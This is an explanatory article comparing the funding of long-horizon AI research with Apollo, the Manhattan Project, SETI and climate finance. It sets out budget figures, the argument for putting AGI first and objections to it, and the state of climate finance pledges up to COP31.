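# Funding for Long-Horizon AI Research Compared with SETI, Climate Work and Other Large Projects

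## The budgets being compared and how they are set

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Since the 1950s, research towards it has shared many funders with other projects whose results are distant or uncertain, such as the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which looks for signals from technological civilisations elsewhere. The same funders are also asked to support work on climate change, whose harms have already begun. People have long disagreed about how much each cause should receive, and the sums in dispute range from tens of millions of dollars a year to trillions.

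Most writers treat "strong AI" and "AGI" as synonyms, although the philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Long-horizon research is research whose main payoff, if any, is expected more than about ten years after the spending. Strong AI fitted that description in 2010. Few academics worked on it openly, and DeepMind, the London company that made it an explicit goal, was only starting out. The field had already been through two "AI winters", periods when funding fell sharply after disappointed expectations.

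By 2026 an industry is pursuing the same aim. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter, up from $1,382 million a year earlier, according to the company's filing to sell shares, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Spending that is expected to earn its return within a few years falls outside the ten-year definition, whatever the spenders eventually hope to build. Some AI research still has a distant payoff, but much AI spending already serves customers, so AI is no longer a fair comparison with SETI, as it was in 2010.

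Three kinds of AI spending are easily confused. Capital spending, which buys lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is by far the largest and makes the headlines. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to keep them from causing serious harm, which includes making them act as intended.

Arguments about which projects should get more money depend on the marginal return, which is how much good the next dollar does. This can be tiny even in a field where the average dollar has done a great deal. The arguments also depend on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for a little under a quarter of the same benefit today. The arguments often assume crowding out, meaning that spending on one thing reduces what is available for another, but comparing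 two budgets does not show whether this happens.

### Five kinds of funder

Legislatures vote money a year at a time. In the United States an agency submits a request, Congress appropriates funds, the agency commits ("obligates") them in contracts, and the payments follow. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) describes this sequence for NASA. A twenty-year project therefore needs about twenty favourable votes, though Congress sometimes loosens the rule and in the 1960s let NASA carry uncommitted money over from one year to the next. Scrutiny also varies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944, while knowing almost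 nothing about it. Apollo, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, went through the ordinary budget process and ended through it too, when NASA wrote in its 1973 budget proposal that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

Research agencies such as the US National Science Foundation leave much of the choice of projects to scientists. Specialists in the field score researchers' proposals, and agency staff fund as many of the best as the budget allows, usually for a few years. Peer review filters out weak work fairly well. Its critics say that reviewers reward what they can judge, which disadvantages proposals in fields with few established specialists or with results expected long after the grant ends. Practice also differs between offices. When the IDA, a US non-profit that advises federal agencies, reviewed federal programmes for early-stage research, it had to ask how each one defined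 "early stage", selected projects and measured success.

Mission agencies fund research to get a particular job done, and they let programme managers choose what to fund. At DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, a manager typically serves for a few years, picks a technical problem, recruits teams to work on it and can stop paying a team that misses its milestones, all without needing a panel's agreement. A remote goal can therefore get money because one manager believes in it, and lose the money when that manager leaves. The method suits a clear goal. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear aim and a government as the customer, while US energy research after the 1973 oil embargo had several conflicting aims and had to satisfy private buyers.

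Companies and investors fund research in the expectation of profit, so they care about appropriability, the degree to which whoever pays for research can capture its benefits. A model that customers rent by the month is more appropriable than a theorem anyone may use. Investors' and companies' patience also depends on the markets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that four of the five largest technology companies building for AI had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. On October 30 the companies of the Nasdaq 100 index lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly for that reason and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a weak forecast. A company can also bind itself to aims other than profit. In its *Amendment No. 3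 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, some $58 billion to $64 billion in all, and tells buyers that it must weigh their financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It is hard to know in advance how much that duty will influence the company's decisions once outside shareholders are waiting for a return.

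Donors can fund what they personally believe in without anyone else's agreement. One donor can fund a small field for a decade, as the investor Yuri Milner set out to do for SETI in 2015 with a pledge of $100 million over ten years. But that funding can end if the donor loses interest or runs out of money. AI is now producing donors as well as attracting them. Rijo notes that Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

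### The sums

The four largest builders of data centres have published plans for 2026 that add up to $740 billion of capital spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. With up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, the total reaches $828 billion. The technology site Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion, while the economics newsletter Apricitas gives $370 billion. Their 2026 plans would therefore be an increase of about 80% on the Tom's Hardware figure, or 100% on the Apricitas one.

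The best-documented total for Apollo, from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, is $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973 before adjusting for inflation, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts peak spending at roughly $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation.

The Congressional Research Service gives a far lower total, $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $145 billion at 2025 prices. One reason for the gap is that the service relied on a NASA series totalling $19.4 billion, which Dreier found omits ground facilities, staff salaries and some of the early work on the Saturn rockets. The other is that Dreier uses NASA's own index of aerospace costs, which has risen faster than prices in general. Full coverage with a general index would give about $190 billion. The wider coverage is plainly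 better, but the choice of index depends on the question. NASA's index estimates what the same programme would cost the agency now, and a general index comes closer to what the country gave up to pay for it.

The Manhattan Project was much smaller. The Brookings think tank puts its cost at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) puts it at $2.2 billion up to 1946, which is $22 billion in 2008 dollars and about $33 billion today. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4% of US output, which was then around $225 billion, so it spent about $0.9 billion that year, or roughly $13 billion in today's money. CRS dates this peak to 1946 and Brookings to 1944. The earlier date is more plausible because by 1946 the plants had been built and the war was over, but the choice hardly affects the estimate, since US output was similar in both years.

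Climate finance is money for cutting emissions or adapting to the effects of climate change, for example with flood defences. Public money going to developing countries is a small share of it. The table below gives only orders of magnitude for SETI, safety research and climate.

| Budget | Per year | Whole project | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI, worldwide | tens of millions of dollars at most | – | order of magnitude |
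| AI safety research | hundreds of millions of dollars | – | order of magnitude; companies publish little |
| Public climate finance for developing countries | around $100 billion | – | order of magnitude |
| All climate finance, public and private | around $2 trillion | – | order of magnitude |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2025 | about $410 billion | – | Tom's Hardware; Apricitas has $370 billion |
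| The same four companies, 2026 plans | up to $740 billion | – | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | about $13 billion at peak | about $33 billion | Congressional Research Service, brought to 2025 prices |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | about $42 billion at peak | about $309 billion | The Planetary Society and Dreier, 2025 dollars |

The climate total is larger than the AI total, but most climate finance is capital spending on things like solar farms, power lines and electric vehicles. It is therefore best compared with spending on data centres. Neither total is a good guide to research funding.

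### One comparison worked several ways

In 2025 dollars, the four companies' spending plans for 2026 come to 2.4 times the cost of the entire Apollo programme. They come to almost 18 times Apollo's spending in its peak year, which is arguably the fairer comparison because it sets one year of spending against another. Without adjusting for inflation, the plans come to nearly 29 times the cost of the whole programme, but that ratio is misleading because a dollar bought much more in 1966.

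The year Apollo funding peaked depends on whether the figures are adjusted for inflation. NASA committed $3.33 billion to Apollo in 1966 and $3.38 billion in 1967, according to the year-by-year accounts in Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, so the peak was 1967 in nominal dollars but 1966 after adjusting for inflation.

Comparing budgets as shares of gross domestic product (GDP) accounts for the US being several times richer than it was in the 1960s, which adjusting for inflation does not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that 0.4% of US GDP is now about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. The four companies' $740 billion is 2.4% of that, six times the 0.4% that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took in their most expensive years.

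Dreier calculates that a programme with Apollo's share of the economy would have cost $641 billion in 2019, or about 3% of that year's US GDP of about $21 trillion. The same share of the 2026 economy would be more than $900 billion. The common claim that more is now spent on AI in a year than Apollo cost in total is true in inflation-adjusted dollars, but not as a share of the economy for these four companies. By that measure, their spending for the year is about four-fifths of Apollo's total, and adding SpaceX does not close the gap.

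These figures include all capital spending, so they overstate spending on AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies ran large data centres before the present boom. They also build outside the United States, so dividing their worldwide spending by American GDP gives only a rough comparison.

Some published comparisons are looser. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with the cost of Apollo and of the Manhattan Project. The AI figure covers more than a decade of investment in AI of every kind, while each of the others is the cost of one government project.

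### How Epoch AI isolates the AI part

US national accounts have no line for AI, so Juniewicz (2026) adds together three components in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, a short analysis for Epoch AI.

The largest is computers and peripheral equipment, for which the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes quarterly investment figures. Businesses bought computers long before the boom, so Juniewicz takes this category's share of GDP from 2015 to 2022, extends the trend to the present and attributes to AI only what lies above the line. The second component is data-centre construction, which the Census Bureau surveys every month. The third is networking equipment, which the official series mixes with ordinary telecoms gear. Here Epoch AI builds its own estimate. The network-equipment maker Arista has 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches, so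 its revenue from those switches implies a market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that to the United States and adds an estimate for a rival type of switch made by the chip company Nvidia. As a formula:

AI share of GDP = (computer investment ÷ GDP − its projected 2015–2022 trend) + (data-centre construction ÷ GDP) + (networking ÷ GDP)

Spending on computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. Counting only the increase as AI spending gives about 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year. That is twice Apollo's share of GDP at its peak, whereas the cruder count gave six times. One year of AI spending at this rate is still less than Apollo's total cost in inflation-adjusted dollars.

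The trend line is the method's weak point. If companies bought more ordinary computers after 2022 for any reason, the method would count the extra spending as AI. If they cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, it would miss some of the AI spending. Epoch AI acknowledges both possibilities. As a check, it points out that growth in the computer series since mid-2023 has closely followed US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which makes a large overestimate unlikely.

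It is more plausible that Epoch AI's figure is too low. Klein (2025), in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, used a similar method with a trend from 2011 to 2022 and found an effect of 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, but warned that official statistics probably fail to capture all the investment of the biggest builders. The company accounts also suggest an undercount. If 70% of the four companies' planned 2026 spending fell within the United States, that alone would be 1.7% of GDP, twice Epoch AI's figure. Some of the difference arises because spending rose during the year, and some is construction unrelated to AI. The rest may well be investment that the national accounts miss. Epoch AI's figure also excludes, by design, everything that American companies build abroad. Worldwide, Epoch AI puts AI capital spending close to $1 trillion a year.

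A wider definition gives a much larger share. Apricitas counts US investment in data-centre buildings, computers and all software, which totals more than $1 trillion a year, or 3.5% of GDP. Roughly three-quarters of that is software, much of which has little to do with AI. With all software included, the boom vastly exceeds the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a share of the economy, as Apricitas writes. On the narrower count, its share is about double that of either project in its peak year.

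### Data-centre spending is not research spending

Researchers use a data centre's chips to run experiments and train new models, but the same chips also run the models that answer customers' questions, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing capacity ("compute") probably does not go to the leading developers. Other firms use it for their own purposes, few of which are steps towards strong AI.

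The Manhattan Project's costs were divided similarly. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that 73% went on plant and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The parallel is limited because the uranium and plutonium factories could do little except make material for bombs, whereas the owner of a data centre can move chips from customers to research within days. Capital spending therefore limits how much research the industry could do, but is a bad measure of how much it does.

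The best public estimate of actual research spending covers one company, Anthropic, in 2025. Epoch AI based it on figures reported by the news site The Information. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It spent $4.1 billion of this on training models, which Epoch AI counts as research compute, and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries and everything else. Some of those salaries went to researchers, so Anthropic's research spending must lie between $4.1 billion and $7 billion.

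"Research compute" includes trial runs and failed experiments as well as the training of the models that a company eventually releases. Epoch AI has tried to separate the training of released models from the rest at MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. It compares each company's research spending over a year with the computation used to train the models it released in a period starting about a quarter later.

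By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The split between research and serving customers is much less certain. At the 2025 proportions, about 60% would go to research, but the customers' share has probably risen because revenue has grown so fast. Even if all of it went to research, the total would be around a twentieth of what the four big builders plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their computing capacity between research, training and inference, but those estimates still have to be converted into dollars. A reasonable guess is that all the leading companies together spend tens of billions of dollars a year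 on research. None of these figures separates safety research from capability research.

Adding company figures together can also count the same spending twice. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity, and Rijo reports that it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total covers roughly two decades, so it is not comparable to a yearly budget. About $121.3 billion of it is due to Google's cloud business, whose data centres already appear in Alphabet's capital spending. Adding Anthropic's commitments to Alphabet's capital spending would count the same machines once when Alphabet builds them and again when Anthropic rents them.

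## The case for putting strong AI first

A table of budgets treats strong AI as one project among several. Its most committed advocates think this is a mistake, because strong AI, if it works, would do much of the other projects' work for them. Their argument for funding it first goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is an input to every other project. Cures, reactors and batteries all start as ideas that someone has to have.
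2. A machine that supplied intelligence cheaply and in quantity would speed up work on disease, energy, climate and most other problems at once.
3. Money spent on research can bring that machine nearer.
4. So a dollar that brings it nearer does more good than a dollar spent on any one of those problems.

Advocates usually add a proviso, that people must be able to keep such a machine under control.

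### From Good to the heads of AI laboratories

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, had made most of the argument by 1962. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard as the hard part. Good thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but that a "baby Newton" would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then teach this machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. After that, medicine and other pressing fields would advance by giant strides every month. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and thought it "cheap at the price". He also expected overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once robots had arrived, and he hoped the machines would suggest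 remedies.

Three years later, Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with a stronger claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000.

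Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, used the prediction to appeal for funds. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows, and "positive" meant that it would turn out well for people. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a conference that he was now telling audiences that he had seven years left, and that the ten years had always assumed a real effort. That condition made the forecast a claim about funding, and also made it hard to refute, because if 2016 passed without strong AI, he could say that society had not tried.

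Goertzel complained in a 2010 essay that society spent more on chocolate than on building strong AI. He wanted funders to back many small teams, which makes sense when nobody knows which design will work. Whether the chocolate comparison still holds depends on which AI spending is counted. The world buys somewhat over $100 billion of chocolate a year. Capital spending on AI is several times that, but the leading companies' research spending is still lower than chocolate sales, probably in the tens of billions.

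DeepMind started out as the kind of small team Goertzel had in mind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis told a Stanford audience that it began with a couple of million dollars and a two-step business plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). For months its first system could not win a single point at the video game Pong, and Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. DeepMind joined Google in 2014, partly because the next steps needed far more computing than a small team could buy. In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis said that ten or more years from now AI might have cured all diseases and helped to develop fusion, better batteries and superconductors. He said he would worry about society without AI, which he compared to the cavalry coming to the rescue.

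Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes the same case in more economic terms. In an essay quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he wrote that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

### The national-security version

Some advocates reach the same conclusion without relying on cures or clean energy. They care about which country gets strong AI first. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China, and all twelve members voted for the report. The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and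 data-centre companies, which would spare the programme some of the yearly votes that Apollo faced. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that lets the Department of Defense move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

The commission did not name a sum, and "Manhattan-like" could mean anything from about $13 billion a year, which is the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending in today's money, to about $122 billion a year, which is the same share of today's economy. The four largest builders of data centres plan to spend several times the larger figure in 2026 without such a programme. A federal effort would therefore matter less for its money than for its power to decide who gets scarce chips and electricity, and what they do with them.

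The proposal matched the mood in Washington, where Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention of regulating AI. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy rather than aim for AGI, and are building up everything from chips to applications for that purpose (Chan, 2026). This weakens the commission's case for racing China to strong AI, though a Chinese company could still build it without the state having made it a goal. The commission's reasoning also applies to any technology a rival might master first, so it doesn't establish that AI should take priority. In 2025 the commission asked Congress for another sweeping initiative, this time on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative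 to beat China* (2025).

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest the US government has come to a Manhattan-style AI project. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and automate parts of their work. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, and the first awards, which the department announced in December 2025, totaled roughly $320 million. The four big builders plan to spend more than that every four hours in 2026. The mission's aim also differs from the one the commission proposed. It pays for applying AI to science, which would be worth doing even if strong AI never came.

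### Is intelligence what holds the other problems back?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the optimists, but he has also offered a good way to test their argument. In a 2024 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a field short of data, laboratories or permits may likewise gain little from more intelligence.

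An editor of Good's 1962 essay raised a similar worry in a note, warning that some problems might resist even a very good machine for a long time. The example given, psychical research, now looks weak, but the point holds for problems where evidence is slow to gather.

The best support for the argument comes from biology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, solved a problem that biologists had worked on for fifty years. DeepMind then published predicted structures for some 200 million proteins for free, and Hassabis says three million researchers now use them. In this case, a lack of intelligence, or of something that could do the same job, was what had limited progress. But AlphaFold could not have learned to predict structures without the roughly 150,000 that laboratories had worked out by experiment over those fifty years. A predicted structure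 is also an early step towards a drug, which still has to go through years of trials in people.

AlphaFold also counts against putting strong AI first, because it was a specialised system that arrived well before anything that could do the full range of intellectual work. A funder in 2016 who cared about disease would have done better to pay for AlphaFold than to wait for a general machine. Hassabis could reply, correctly, that the same team had learned the methods from its earlier work on games, which it did in pursuit of AGI. The choice between general and specialised research is therefore less stark than the argument requires.

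Climate change is a harder test of the case for putting AI first. Hassabis told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action to happen fast enough to matter, which left only more technology, including new kinds of energy developed with AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has gone further and used the same pessimism to excuse the emissions from AI's data centres. Critics agree that politics is slow, but conclude that the effort should therefore go into politics.

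The disagreement is about what a breakthrough would do. If AI helped to invent a source of energy much cheaper than coal and gas, people would buy it for their own benefit and no treaty would be necessary. This has already partly happened with solar power, which more people bought as its price fell steeply in the 2010s. Even then, somebody has to build the power lines, win over the neighbours and replace factories that still work. Flood defences need concrete and public money far more than they need new ideas. Hassabis himself acknowledged that the infrastructure for his most distant hopes, such as mining asteroids, would take decades to build.

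AI developers are running into the same limit. The computer scientist Andrew Chien told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's planned data centres would draw power equal to about 20% of the Texas grid. Altman would like nuclear reactors to supply much of that kind of demand, but reactors take many years to build. OpenAI has access to more machine intelligence than almost anyone, and it still has to wait for construction. Intelligence seems to be a real limit on technical climate work but a much weaker one on climate politics, so the argument is more persuasive for fusion or batteries than for climate policy as a whole.

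### How much money the argument can justify

Altman told students in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI burned through $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and was on the way to AGI (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*). He gave his reasons in the essay *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon.

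A logarithm means that every equal step costs ten times as much as the one before. If one step takes spending from $1 billion to $10 billion, the next takes it to $100 billion. Suppose that each step multiplies the value of the result by some factor k. In symbols, with R for resources and V for value:

V ∝ R^(log₁₀ k)

If k is below 10, each extra dollar brings less than the last. If k is exactly 10, returns are constant, and if it is above 10, they rise. Altman's claim about value amounts to saying that k keeps growing and eventually passes 10. The argument depends on this claim, but the essay offers no measurement of k's growth. There is a good deal of evidence for the relation between resources and performance, but that relation alone implies steeply rising costs.

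Advocates also tend to credit the next dollar with the whole value of strong AI, but if someone is going to build it anyway, the dollar only brings the date forward. Suppose, for illustration, that strong AI would be worth $10 trillion a year. An extra $1 billion would then pay for itself if it brought strong AI 53 minutes closer. To beat a health or climate project that returns ten dollars for each dollar spent, it would have to save almost nine hours. These requirements are small, which explains why the argument appeals to people who expect so much from the technology. Still, money that failed to meet them would be wasted, however valuable strong AI might be. In 2010 a billion dollars would have been many times the budget for openly pursuing strong AI. By 2026 it is about a thousandth of one year's worldwide capital spending on AI, so it is much less clear that it would change the date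 at all.

Altman has also argued that more computing would spare society from choosing between causes. TechRadar's *Sam Altman's vision for AI is huge* (2025) reports that he wrote that if ten gigawatts of computing could either cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, nobody would want to choose, "so let's go build". Building more relieves the shortage of computing, but it takes electricity, chips and capital that could be used for other things, so society still has to choose, just earlier.

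### The objection that AGI ends the debate

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, criticises AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and absolute that it takes priority over everything else by default. The institute complains that people who promised technological fixes for social problems once had to explain how they would work, while those promising AGI say only that everything will change. Its main example is Schmidt's remark about data centres, which it says hides the work of finding political will, cooperating across borders and helping people to rebuild their homes. It also says that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing to companies that already control the data and computing, and turns software experts into authorities on medicine or education.

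Much of this fairly describes how people use the argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, since a claim can be both convenient for the seller and true. The best reply is to produce results, and some parts of the objection have held up better than others. Writing in 2025, the institute cited scholars who hold that large models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have already made. It also dismissed the industry's tests as closed questions with known answers. Yet in May of that year Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on large language models, had found a method that nobody had written down before for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

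The result helps less with the complaint about mechanism. A mathematician can check such a method without building anything or persuading the public, so mathematics is very different from climate policy. Hassabis also set a higher bar for strong AI than solving mathematical conjectures, which was to come up with conjectures worth solving.

The institute's most practical worry is that politicians who expect strong AI to produce many discoveries soon may decide they no longer need to fund science. That would be a mistake even if the whole case for strong AI is right, because the next AlphaFold, like the first, will need to learn from decades of other people's measurements.

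## The case for putting climate and other urgent problems first

People who would put climate change first point to damage that researchers can already measure. They add that waiting makes the damage worse, that most of the remedies exist and need only funding, and that rich countries have already agreed to pay. Advocates of strong AI, by contrast, ask funders to pay for a machine even though nobody can say when it will arrive.

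*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that climate change has made people in low- and lower-middle-income countries 4% to 12% poorer in GDP per person. The estimate comes from a model, because nobody can observe how those economies would have grown without warming, and its wide range fairly reflects the uncertainty. Even 4% is a large loss for people with little to spare. The report also puts worldwide losses from disasters in 2024 at $320 billion. This figure is weaker evidence of harm from climate change, because disaster losses also grow when people build more in exposed places.

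### Why delay raises the bill

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends on the running total of emissions more than on any one year's. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, put the relation at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C:

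warming ≈ 0.45°C × (total emissions in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000)

The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds about 0.018°C of warming. Ten years of delay at that rate add almost 0.2°C. Later cuts can prevent further warming, but reversing that 0.2°C would require removing carbon dioxide from the air, which costs hundreds of dollars a tonne with today's machines. Equipment built during the delay would also keep emitting afterward; a coal-fired steel plant built this year may run for decades.

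Electricity from new solar panels cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010, largely because governments and early customers bought panels while they were still expensive, and manufacturers learned from making them. One advantage of waiting is that clean technology gets cheaper, but cheap solar power would have come much later if everyone had waited for it.

### Remedies and the duty to pay

Flood walls, heat warnings and clean cookers need no scientific breakthrough. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the World Health Organization urged countries to expand six such measures, which it thinks could save 1.6 million lives a year. The largest gain the article describes, 1.2 million lives a year from cleaner air, would come from making fossil fuel prices reflect the harm the fuels do to health. That measure would also raise an estimated $5.4 trillion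 a year in tax, but too few politicians are willing to raise the price of petrol.

The claim that known remedies lack only money is therefore too strong. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also warns that weak institutions are delaying adaptation projects and that finance alone will not be enough. Still, money would let a weak ministry hire engineers it could not otherwise afford.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges developed countries to provide climate finance to developing ones. Hartzell's *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker* describes this as part of a bargain in which every country agreed to do more, and the richer ones agreed to support those that had done least to cause the problem and would suffer first. The obligation is more like a debt than a donation, so a country cannot drop it just because another cause would do more good with the money. The comparison has limits, because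 the treaty sets no sum for any country and no penalty for paying too little. The treaty also binds only governments, so it gives a private investor no reason to choose a wind farm over a data centre.

### How the money stands

The most detailed count of climate spending is the one Abraham and colleagues compile for the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation. Their total for 2024 is $2.0 trillion, up 6% from 2023, and their early estimate for 2025 is about $2.06 trillion. The UN's climate body puts the average for 2023 and 2024 at $1.9 trillion a year, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026), so the total is not in much doubt. Private money made up 62% of the total over those two years.

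| Purpose, 2024 | Private | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | about $1,230 billion | about $680 billion | $1,907 billion |
| Adaptation | about $4 billion | about $60 billion | $64 billion |
| Both at once | – | – | $36 billion |

Cutting emissions gets thirty times as much funding as adaptation. Part of that gap arises because public funders usually count the whole cost of a project that cuts emissions, but only the part of a project that helps people adapt. If a city rebuilds a bridge and makes it higher because of floods, only the cost of the extra height may count. Better accounting would narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

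The money is also concentrated in rich countries and China, which receive about 80% of it. The countries the UN classifies as least developed received $36 billion in 2024, less than 2% of the total.

Rich countries owe poorer ones a much smaller sum. In 2024, at the UN climate conference in Baku, governments agreed that developed countries would "take the lead" in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. Grants, loans from development banks and private investment that public money brings in all count towards it. Poorer countries were furious at the offer, which they thought paltry, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put the flow at $136.7 billion in 2024, up 3% on the year before. Reaching $300 billion by 2035 would take growth of about 7% a year. Abraham and colleagues, who also include public money passing between rich countries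 and between poor ones, found that international public finance fell by 6% in 2024.

The funding shortfall is clearest for adaptation in developing countries. *Ready? Not*, UNEP's 2026 report on adaptation, estimates that these countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. International public funders gave them between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, only $1 billion more than in 2023, according to allAfrica (2026). The estimated need is about ten times that amount, and it could double if it included what private firms must spend to protect themselves.

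In 2025 governments called for at least a tripling of this money by 2035, but they did not say what amount they meant to triple. UNEP therefore gives a range of $85 billion to $120 billion a year. The lower figure is three times the 2024 flow, and the upper is three times the $40 billion that countries had promised to reach by 2025. After a decade of inflation, amounts in this range would cover only 20% to 29% of the need.

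Negotiators meant to settle the starting amount at COP31, the UN conference in Antalya in November 2026. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Heatmap News (*The Dark Cloud Hanging Over COP31*, 2026) that the European Union was blocking an agreement. The conference closed without adopting its main political text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU's threat to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. Kowalzig (2026), in *COP31*, credits the EU with resisting the oil producers but argues that it had already lost the trust of possible allies by refusing to discuss new money. EU governments deny that finance was a cause. Both explanations could be true, since countries that expect no help have less reason to accept costly promises.

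### What the fall in pledges measures

Rich countries have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public climate finance for the next few years, down more than 70% from around $40 billion. Gabbatiss calculated the drop for the news site Carbon Brief, using a list of national pledges kept by the environmental groups NRDC and E3G (*Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, 2026).

Governments make these pledges for several years at a time, and the periods differ, so Gabbatiss converted each total into an amount per year. A pledge of $10 billion over five years counts as $2 billion a year, even if the government plans to spend most of it at the end. Adding the yearly amounts gives one total for the old pledges, nearly all of which expired in 2025, and another for the new pledges, which cover the rest of the 2020s.

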